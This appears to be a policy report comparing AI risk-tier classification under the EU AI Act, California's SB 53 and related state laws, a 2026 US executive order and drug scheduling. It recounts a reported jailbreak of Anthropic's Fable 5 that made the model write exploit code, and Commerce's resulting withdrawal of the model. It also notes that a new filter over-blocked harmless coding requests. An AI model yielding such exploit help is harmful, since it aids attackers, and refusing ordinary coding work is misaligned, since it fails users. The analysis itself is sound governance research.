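According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that its model will meet it. Companies reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before a large pre-training run starts. The notice can therefore arrive months before there is a finished model to test. The Commission does not expect notices from developers whose models stay below 10^25 floating-point operations, unless it has designated the model.

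With its notice, the developer may argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. One way to do this is to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model that lacks them does not create the kind of risk the tier is meant to address. If the Commission rejects the arguments as insufficient, the model stays in the tier.

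The burden of proof is on the developer throughout. The extra duties start when the model meets the condition, and they still apply while the developer argues for an exemption. If the Commission accepts the argument, the model leaves the tier from that moment on. By keeping a doubtful model above the threshold in the tier until its developer proves that it should not be there, the legislators built in some of the precaution that companies apply voluntarily when they cannot rule out a capability.

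Adding safeguards generally does not take a model out of the stricter tier. In the European Commission's view, such a model still presents a systemic risk, though the safeguards may make that risk acceptable. Anthropic follows similar logic when it tests its models for weapons-related abilities without their customer-facing filters. If safeguards could take a model out, a developer could install them, leave the tier, and then be free to remove them.

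Rebuttals can partly make up for an outdated threshold. As the best models improve, it becomes easier for a developer to show that a model just above 10^25 FLOP is clearly behind them. But each developer has to make its own case and the Commission has to judge it, which becomes a lot of work if many models exceed the threshold. Raising the threshold once would give all of them the same relief without individual reviews.

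### When the Commission designates a model

The second route has no compute threshold. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement. It can also do so when it learns of a model with systemic risks whose developer never notified the Commission.

The criteria are in Annex XIII to the Act. Recital 111 gives examples: the size or quality of the training data, the number of business and individual users, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. For AI agents, the European Commission says that autonomy and tool use can be decisive. Under these criteria, the Commission can add a model to the tier if the software around it has made it dangerous, even without new training. It can also add a model of ordinary ability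 if so many people and companies depend on it that a fault would spread widely.

Annex XIII is meant to support an overall assessment, so two careful officials could disagree about how to weigh a million users against a high degree of autonomy. Anthropic's decisions about its higher weapons threshold are similar, because the company also gathers several kinds of evidence and then makes a judgement. An important difference is that the Commission, unlike Anthropic, does not sell the model it is classifying.

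After designation, a developer must wait at least six months before asking for reassessment, and must give objective, detailed reasons that are new since the decision. The Commission may decline to reassess. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. At the pace of Anthropic's releases in autumn 2026, a mistaken designation could outlast the model's commercial life. But the delay protects the Commission from rearguing the same case every few weeks, and a developer that thinks the decision unlawful can still challenge it in the EU's courts.

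This six-month procedure applies only to models the Commission has designated. The article sets no equivalent timetable for a developer whose rebuttal of the compute presumption fails. The Commission says, however, that it may consider new information submitted after the notice, and that its decision can set out conditions for reassessing the model.

### Has the Commission designated anything?

The Commission's public statements do not show whether it has designated any model. It names no designated model in its pages on the two articles, its answers to developers' questions, or the press release that announced the start of enforcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026). Article 52 requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and kept up to date, with protection for trade secrets, but these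 documents neither include such a list nor state that no models have been designated.

There are two reasons to expect few designations so far. The 60-member scientific panel had only recently held its first meeting when the Commission issued that press release in late July 2026, so it had had little time to send alerts. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, also reported on an internal document in which the Commission gave low priority to further rules on the criteria for designating systemic-risk models. The Commission can still use the existing criteria, but designation was evidently not a priority for it in 2026.

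The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, has nevertheless begun supervision. It has held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with developers since 2025. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to demand information, request access to a model for testing, require measures to reduce risk, and impose fines. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their extra duties. The AI Office must therefore regard some models as already in the tier, but they could have entered through the compute presumption, which requires no designation.

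So far, the visible part of the EU system begins with the developer's own count. But the Commission can use its new powers to ask for the records behind that count and to test a model whose developer claims it lags behind the frontier.

### A threshold the Commission can change

The Commission can change the Act's threshold without a new law. Article 51 requires it to do so, and to add benchmarks and indicators, when advances such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission makes these changes through a delegated act, a rule that it writes itself and that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of national governments objects. It can revise the Annex XIII criteria in the same way.

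The Commission judges when a change is necessary, even though the instruction sounds mandatory. The figure is still 10^25 in the text of 27 July 2026, almost two years after the Act entered into force. The Commission has done some of the preparation for a change. In October 2025, its Joint Research Centre published six reports on subjects including compute thresholds, safety benchmarks and the use of a model's reach as a criterion, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). The Commission has also said that it could add thresholds alongside the existing one.

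Developers have less influence over the threshold than over the duties. They helped draw up the EU's code of practice, which sets out how they can comply once a model is in the tier. But the European Commission reserved the classification criteria and thresholds for its own decisions and delegated acts. This division makes sense if developers know more about testing and securing models than about how much risk Europeans should accept.

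### California's number spreads to New York and Illinois

The American threshold comes from Executive Order 14110 on AI, issued in 2023, which required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but state legislators kept the number. According to Maldonado in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, no model on the market exceeded the threshold when the order came out. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, became the first to do so in February 2025.

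California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its strictest rules apply only to "large" developers of such models, meaning those with annual revenue of $500 million or more. That figure includes the revenue of affiliated companies, so a parent company cannot avoid the strictest rules by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with few sales.

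The $500 million revenue threshold probably exempts few developers that would struggle to pay for compliance. The Commission thought a training run of 10^25 operations cost tens of millions of euros, so at those prices a run of 10^26 would cost hundreds of millions. A company that can spend this much with less than $500 million in revenue is probably a well-funded start-up.

New York's RAISE Act originally used a similar compute threshold but added a minimum of $100 million in computing costs and explicitly covered distilled models. In March 2026, amendments replaced both provisions with California's language. Illinois's SB 315 and a draft federal bill with bipartisan support use the same definition. A developer working across the three states now has one definition to follow, but New York's law no longer explicitly addresses distillation.

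In California, no agency lists frontier models or tells a company that it has become a large developer. The company compares its own compute and revenue with the thresholds in the statute, and the state's attorney general can take it to court if it gets this wrong. The company therefore classifies itself, but under a rule it didn't write. That rule leaves less room for judgement than Anthropic's or OpenAI's frameworks do, since lawyers could disagree about which operations to count but wouldn't have to assess whether a model has good scientific taste.

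California's threshold is harder to change than the EU's. Each year the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions and recommends changes, but the legislature has to enact them. Unlike the vetoed SB 1047, SB 53 lets only elected legislators reset the compute figure, which gives the threshold a stronger democratic basis but makes it slower to update. A legislature can rewrite a definition quickly, as New York's did, but New York was copying another state's text and did not have to work out a new number.

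### Developers still write the finer tiers

The state laws sort models into only two groups, above and below 10^26 training operations. They do not define the point at which a model becomes too helpful to someone trying to make biological weapons. California instead requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and those thresholds may have several tiers.

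*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey thinks mandatory transparency is the right place to start because detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology.

Legislators require a company such as Anthropic to have a framework but let it decide what belongs in it. The three companies' biological thresholds can therefore still differ. But each company must now state its thresholds publicly, and departing from them can break the law. Before, a developer that quietly ignored its own policy risked mainly its reputation.

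That benefits the public, but it does not solve the problem METR and Mowshowitz identified in Anthropic's methods. A developer can follow its framework exactly and still misjudge the evidence, or write a lenient framework and comply with it fully. For the most consequential classifications, the state laws make a company's voluntary promises enforceable but let the company decide what to promise.

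### What better methods do to a fixed number

Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that reaching a given capability takes about a sixth as many training operations as it did a year earlier. At that rate, a capability that once required 10^26 operations would require about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later.

| Time elapsed | Operations needed | Relative to the US states' threshold (10^26) | Relative to the EU's threshold (10^25) |
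|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | At the threshold | Above |
| One year | 1.7 × 10^25 | Below | Above |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| Three years | 4.6 × 10^23 | Below | Below |

At this rate, the tenfold gap between the American and European thresholds equals only about 15 months of progress. By December 2026, 28 months after the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, a sixfold annual gain would have cut the compute needed for any given capability by a factor of about 65. A capability that took 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, when the Act entered into force would now take about 1.5 × 10^23. That is close to 10^23, the level at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. The sixfold rate is an estimate, and progress may be faster for some abilities than for others, but even threefold annual gains would have cut the requirement by a factor of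 about 13.

Whether the threshold should therefore fall depends on what the tier is for. As a simplification, suppose that a model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used. If legislators want to catch every model above a fixed level of danger, then:

compute needed = fixed level of danger ÷ efficiency

The right threshold falls sixfold each year. But if regulators want to catch models that match the best, differences in efficiency cancel out as long as all developers use similar methods. The threshold then depends on the size of the largest training runs and should rise as they grow.

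The EU defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models. The state laws concern catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, which is closer to a fixed standard of harm. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is no less dangerous because a newer model gives better help. By this reasoning, California has more cause than the EU to lower its threshold, yet California's is ten times as high.

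### Too many models and too few

Kaplan and McCandlish both disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26 operations, so the American threshold misses important models from a leading developer. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer under California's law, since one model above the threshold is enough. But the law's duties for individual models, such as publishing a report when a frontier model is released, depend on that model's compute. A Claude model that used 5 × 10^25 operations would be in the EU's high tier but not California's.

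Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude models' training compute have typically been too high. This weakens one claimed advantage of compute as a measure, which is that it can be checked. An official with access to a company's records can verify its count, but a journalist or a rival apparently cannot do so with much accuracy, so a threshold based on compute needs someone with the legal power to see the records.

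Evidence also suggests that the threshold will cover too many models. Maldonado cites a projection by Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Maldonado objects that legislators meant to cover only a handful of systems, and that risk frameworks, audits and reports will burden developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. If outsiders tend to overestimate training compute, as Kaplan found for Claude, the true number could be lower, but probably not low enough to remove the concern.

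I would be wrong, however, to treat 200 models as proof of over-classification.

A model trained with 10^26 operations in 2030 will benefit from five more years of improvements in methods than Grok 3 did, so it should be considerably more capable. If Grok 3 needed the extra duties in 2025, the later model needs them too, unless something else has changed. The most plausible change is that society has become better at defending itself. The European Commission allows for this, saying that membership of the tier may change with "potential societal adaptation to increasingly advanced models". Hospitals, software companies and police forces, for example, may learn to cope with abilities that once seemed alarming. Anyone who wants to release those 200 models from the tier should have to show that such adaptation has happened, and the number of models is not evidence that it has.

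### Compute as a first filter

Because developers can calculate compute in advance, EU officials can start discussing security and testing with a company while it is still planning a training run.

Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal AI testing body, to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. This would fit the purpose of the laws better. But developers would not know in advance whether their next model would be covered, so a government that wanted early notice would still need to use compute or a similar measure.

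A threshold can be rougher if crossing it leads only to a notice and a closer look, because a mistake then does little harm. The EU applies its full set of duties at once, which makes over-classification more burdensome, but it lets developers rebut the presumption. California doesn't allow rebuttal, but its duties are mostly to publish, report and follow the company's own framework, so a large developer with a harmless model above the threshold is burdened less than it would be under a licensing system.

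Missed models are the harder problem. Maldonado points out that newer reasoning models do much of their computing when they answer a question, and training compute does not include that work. Together with distillation and better methods, this will put a growing number of capable models below any fixed threshold. California's definition has no other way to cover them. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but the developer of a model below 10^25 FLOP is not expected to tell the Commission that it exists. The Commission can instead learn of the model from the scientific panel, its own monitoring, or people who work with the developer, for whom the AI Office has opened a secure whistleblowing channel.

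## What happened when the US government began classifying models itself?

None of the three state laws lets an official put a named model in the high tier. On 2 June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which created a way for the federal government to do so. Ten days later, before the new federal tier had a threshold, the Commerce Department used older export-control powers to force two Anthropic models off the market.

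### What the order set up

Section 3 of the order gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capability and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see how its model scored.

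The text in the Federal Register is less clear about who labels each model. It gives the NSA director control of the threshold, but says only that developers can "engage the Federal Government" to learn whether a model under development qualifies. Because the threshold is secret, the agency that controls it will in practice largely decide which models meet it.

The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for early access. A developer can let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The aim is to let operators of critical infrastructure use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers can.

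The label brings no compulsory duties, and developers do not have to contact the government. Section 3 says nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks.

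That disclaimer covers only section 3. Section 5 preserves every power agencies already hold under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were one model with two sets of safeguards, as were the 5.2 versions that followed in November. Anthropic gave Mythos, the less filtered version, only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

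At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter. The law firm HSF Kramer writes that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

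Commerce restored access in stages, starting with Mythos 5, the model with fewer filters. On 26 June, Commerce approved it only for a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. On 30 June, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned to the public the next day.

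By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported weakness in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. It had also promised the government earlier access to important models, staff to help with testing, and computing power. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* links the decision to these security commitments. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the aim more broadly, writing that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

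### How serious was the weakness?

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the public explanation, which came from David Sacks, the former White House adviser. By his account, a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and presented the export order as a last resort.

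Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives a very different account. Anthropic says the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that the model had identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It adds that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

According to Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers got Fable to find several vulnerabilities and, for one of them, to write code showing how to exploit it. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

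If those results are right, an attacker gained nothing new from what Fable produced. But they don't show whether the same technique could have drawn out something more harmful. Anthropic says the underlying model is better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws, so a gap in Fable's filters could expose more than a gap in GPT-5.5's.

Anthropic replies that its filters deliberately block many harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and that the technique got past only those blocks. It also reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the department's own experts thought that of the old safeguards, the case for an emergency order looks weak. But both claims come from Anthropic, and the government has published no evidence to compare with them.

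The letter also departed from the executive order, which classifies models by what they can do, whereas Commerce acted because of a weakness in one model's safeguards. It makes sense to consider safeguards when restricting a release, because the public uses the model with them in place. But officials then need a standard for how bad a jailbreak must be to justify a restriction, and Anthropic points out that the industry had none. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it.

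### Which law allowed it?

The government has not published the letter or its legal basis, so lawyers have had to infer both from Anthropic's description. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* and Rozenshtein point to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which Commerce controls exports of goods and technology with civilian and military uses.

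On this reading, the order combined two existing tools. The first is the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. This would explain why the letter covered Anthropic's own staff. The second is the "is informed" letter, which Commerce can send to a company to impose a licence requirement immediately and without public comment. Commerce had often used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

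Rozenshtein finds the authority plausible but sees a weakness in applying it to remote use. A model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are clearly technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer types a question. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law fell short. Commerce could argue that the model's answers are controlled technology, but to justify a ban on all foreign use it would then have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work.

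Just Security adds that the power to send these letters concerns activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, and calls this letter's breadth unprecedented. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, so it did not test these arguments in court. But one customer, the legal technology company Legion, sued over the order after its Canadian teams lost access, according to HSF Kramer.

### OpenAI's limited preview

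On 25 June, with Fable still offline, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

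OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it announced GPT-5.6 as a preview for a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company presented the preview as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

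Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI released the model the next day, after a 13-day preview. Officials have not said publicly what they learned during the preview or what would have led them to refuse.

These two interventions came before the deadline for the executive order's benchmark and threshold, and neither depended on the new label.

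| | Covered frontier models | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | NSA director, after consultation | Commerce Department | Two White House offices |
| Grounds | Cyber capability above a classified threshold | A reported jailbreak | Unspecified security concerns |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding | A request |
| Effect on the model | Up to 30 days of government access before release to partners | No public access for 18 days | Limited preview for 13 days |

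### The framework that nobody published

On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen it on the morning of 4 August, when the administration was due to brief companies.

Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended the briefing. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the document. Forlini's sources described it as a current draft, but the official had said it was final. Semafor noted that uninvited companies might have to decide whether to join a scheme whose terms they had not seen.

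The programme was running by late August. The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell which models released that autumn, if any, received the label.

A lawsuit seeking disclosure from federal agencies followed. On 3 September, Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported the lawsuit's allegation that secrecy could conceal corruption, as well as criticism of the framework from the advocacy group Protect Democracy. The framework was still secret then and is not known to have been released since.

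### The deadline for outside auditors

The White House has since obtained a separate voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed at the end of September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to work on AI, headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

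That task force met the six companies on 3 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the task force gave them a deadline of 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The date is right, but the companies agreed to it and no law enforces it. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says they will form an internal team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety" by then. They must also have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date.

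Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no set deadline. The published commitments also do not require them to decide whether a model belongs in a high tier. An auditor could find a company's controls poor without changing how the NSA or the company classifies the model.

### Is it licensing in all but name?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The think tank concedes that no single step amounts to licensing and that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but it bases its case on the sequence of events. The government pulled one company's models, and two weeks later another company held back its launch when officials asked. The think tank argues that any developer would then understand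 what might happen if it refused.

HSF Kramer similarly advises, from a business standpoint, that staying out is risky because of the threat of sudden export controls. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill that would require approval before release, would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

OpenAI does not say that it acted out of fear, and Fortune (2026) noted that the company called its own limits voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case. But OpenAI also said it had accepted the preview as "the strongest path to broader availability", which suggests that it did not feel free to launch on its original date.

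The request worked much like a licence for GPT-5.6, since the product was not released until officials agreed. If the lawyers are right that Commerce imposed an export licence requirement, Fable and Mythos faced something close to a literal licence. There is much less evidence about the months since. Neither the framework nor the list of participants is public, so it is unclear whether later models were held back for approval or officials merely looked at them.

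The arrangement also gives companies no assurance that they may sell their product, as an ordinary licence would. Anthropic worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and Commerce still ordered the model withdrawn three days after release. Developers can therefore do much of the work of seeking permission without being able to rely on the result.

Chinese developers do not face this pressure. Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws as Fable, according to Anthropic's tests, but the executive order's framework is voluntary, and Chinese companies have little reason to give the NSA early access.

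### The case for secrecy and speed

Officials have not publicly explained why they kept the framework secret. Forlini could not establish whether the reason was national security, a wish to avoid outside comment or something else. There is a good case for keeping the benchmark itself classified, since a published test could help attackers and its answers might include flaws in systems that people still use.

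That argument does not apply to the procedure. The executive order requires the benchmarking process to be classified, but not the framework for working with developers. The government could publish who decides, how long a review lasts, what a label leads to and how a company can object, while keeping every test question secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

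A Semafor columnist compared the secrecy with drug approval and car safety, where the public would not accept hidden tests. But the columnist suspected that officials had little to hide because the government's methods were still immature. If so, the government has a reason to publish a rough version of its methods and let outside researchers improve it.

The argument for speed is stronger. If a publicly available model really could be turned into a cyber weapon, a rule that took months to write would come too late. But the government could have issued its emergency order on 12 June and published its reasons a week or two later, once Anthropic had blocked the technique. With the filter in place at the end of June, describing the jailbreak in general terms would have carried little risk, as Anthropic's own account shows.

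### How the government does on the five tests

The government's main strength is speed. Commerce acted within three days of Fable's release and reversed itself 18 days later, while the EU's rules require a six-month wait for reassessment. But moving this fast also means officials can impose a mistaken order before anybody has checked it.

The NSA is well placed to judge what hostile states could do with a model, and few companies know as much about cyberattacks. But the NSA did not issue the June order, and officials have not shown that government experts reproduced and graded Amazon's finding before the letter went out. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the executive order leaves unclear what resources the benchmark needs and which organisations should do the technical work.

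The government does not sell the models it judges, but it was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. The order may have been a punishment, but outsiders cannot tell without published reasons. The NSA also has its own interest, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June directs the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. A wider tier could give the NSA more of the models it wants to use.

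The June decisions seem inconsistent. Anthropic lost two products worldwide, OpenAI got a request, and the other models that could produce the same exploit code stayed on sale. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to apply similar controls to models with comparable cyber capabilities. A single threshold applied by the NSA could treat companies more evenly, but only people with access to classified results could check whether it did.

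The process is weakest in how little it lets those affected challenge a decision. The executive order creates no right that a company can enforce in court, and the companies affected in June had no published standard to argue from. Anthropic got its models back by negotiating, which was quick but depended on having something to offer. Its customers weren't part of those talks. Allied governments were among those affected, and Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that many of them were already using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, concluded that a country dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight".

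## How does drug scheduling decide, and how well does it work?

The Commerce Department pulled Fable 5 from the market without a published standard or a hearing. American drug law has had both since 1970, when Congress passed the Controlled Substances Act. Officials place each controlled drug in one of five schedules, which determine how doctors may prescribe it, how securely companies must store it and how long a trafficker may spend in prison. Manufacturers supply much of the evidence on new medicines but do not choose the schedule.

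### What each schedule requires

The Act requires the Attorney General to make three findings before placing a drug in a schedule (U.S. Code, *Authority To Control; Standards and Schedules*, 2024).

| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Accepted medical use in the US | Third finding | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | None | No accepted safety under medical supervision | Heroin, LSD |
| II | High | Yes, perhaps with severe restrictions | Abuse may cause severe dependence | Fentanyl, cocaine |
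| III | Less than I and II | Yes | Moderate or low physical dependence, or high psychological dependence | Anabolic steroids |
| IV | Low relative to III | Yes | Limited dependence relative to III | Phenobarbital |
| V | Low relative to IV | Yes | Limited dependence relative to IV | Medicines with small amounts of codeine |

The schedules therefore weigh medical use as well as danger. Fentanyl kills far more Americans than LSD does, but it is one schedule lower because hospitals use it. The AI tiers described so far leave usefulness out. OpenAI put Astra in its Critical tier because of what the model could do in an attack, regardless of its value to people defending their systems.

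Classifying drugs by both danger and usefulness also leaves a gap. Only Schedule I covers drugs with no accepted medical use, and it requires a high potential for abuse. A drug with a modest potential for abuse and no accepted medical use therefore fits none of the five schedules. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has kept such drugs in Schedule I anyway, so their lack of accepted medical use alone determines their schedule.

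Congress did not define the phrases that largely determine how a drug is scheduled, such as "currently accepted medical use". According to *How Marijuana Rescheduling Could Transform the Controlled Substances Act* (Kreit, 2026), the DEA has long read these phrases strictly, and a disagreement within the federal government about their meaning lies behind the current attempt to reschedule marijuana.

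### Scientists evaluate and the DEA decides

Congress wrote the first schedules. The Attorney General can change them by rule but generally delegates this power to the DEA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances*. The DEA can start the process itself, the health secretary can request it, and any interested party can petition for it.

Before proposing to control a drug or free it from control, the DEA must ask the Department of Health and Human Services for a scientific and medical evaluation. Eight factors guide the decision:

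1. the drug's actual or relative potential for abuse
2. the evidence on its pharmacological effects
3. the state of scientific knowledge about it
4. how people have abused it in the past and how they do so now
5. how widespread, long-lasting and serious that abuse is
6. the risk to public health
7. the risk of psychological or physical dependence
8. whether it is an immediate precursor, a chemical one step away from a drug already under control

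The health department evaluates the second, third, sixth, seventh and eighth factors, and any scientific questions raised by the other three. Its Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does most of this evaluation.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) makes scientific and medical findings that bind the DEA, and if HHS recommends not controlling a drug, the DEA may not control it. The law is less clear about what happens when the two disagree over which schedule to use. In 2024, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the HHS recommendation binds the DEA until formal rulemaking begins, and that the DEA owes it "significant deference" after that, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Word That Decides Every Drug Sentence in America* (2026).

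The DEA then proposes a rule, and those with a stake in it can ask for a hearing. An administrative law judge within the agency takes evidence and makes a recommendation, which the head of the DEA can reject. Anyone harmed by the final rule can challenge it in a federal appeals court, which accepts the agency's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them.

In September 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of how drug scheduling works. According to Bureaucracy Times, the GAO found that the DEA acted on 208 substances between 2020 and 2025 and obtained a health evaluation for all 95 that required one. The DEA followed the health department's recommendation in all 84 cases that had reached a final decision. Hasse (2026) also reports this last count in *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About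 Missing Paperwork*.

The agreement could mean that the scientists' advice controls the outcome, or that the two agencies settle their differences before putting anything in writing. Marks (2025), in *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers*, argues that the division has collapsed since 1970 and that law enforcement officials have taken over powers that Congress reserved for health experts. A perfect record of agreement cannot refute that. For the other 113 substances, more than half the total, the DEA did not have to request an evaluation at all.

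The auditors were more worried about the lack of written rules. The FDA has never defined "potential for abuse" in writing, although it is the first of the eight factors, and its officials told the auditors that they rely on professional judgement. They admitted that this causes trouble when a drug is unlike any already in the schedules. One such drug was xylazine, a veterinary sedative that dealers mix into street drugs. The DEA waited three years for the FDA's evaluation and had still not finished its own review by spring 2026. The Act sets no fixed deadline for the health department, only "a reasonable time".

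Anthropic's staff rely on the same kind of judgement when applying the company's higher weapons threshold. Moving the decision to a government agency does not create a pass mark, and drug scheduling still has none after 56 years.

### The faster routes

Congress has added several ways around the full procedure, and each leaves out a different safeguard.

| Route | What the government can skip | How long the result lasts |
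|---|---|---|
| New medicine | Public comment before the rule takes effect | Until a final rule |
| Temporary scheduling | The health evaluation, the hearing and direct court review | Two years, plus one if a permanent case is under way |
| Analogue rule | Listing the substance in advance | Courts decide case by case |
| Treaty order | The findings, the health evaluation and the hearing | Until somebody changes it |
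| Act of Congress | All of the above | Until somebody changes it |

The route for new medicines sacrifices the least to save time, because Congress set a deadline for the DEA and kept the scientific evaluation first. When the health department recommends a schedule for a new drug, the DEA must issue a rule within 90 days of the recommendation or the drug's approval, whichever is later. The rule takes effect immediately, and comments and any hearing follow.

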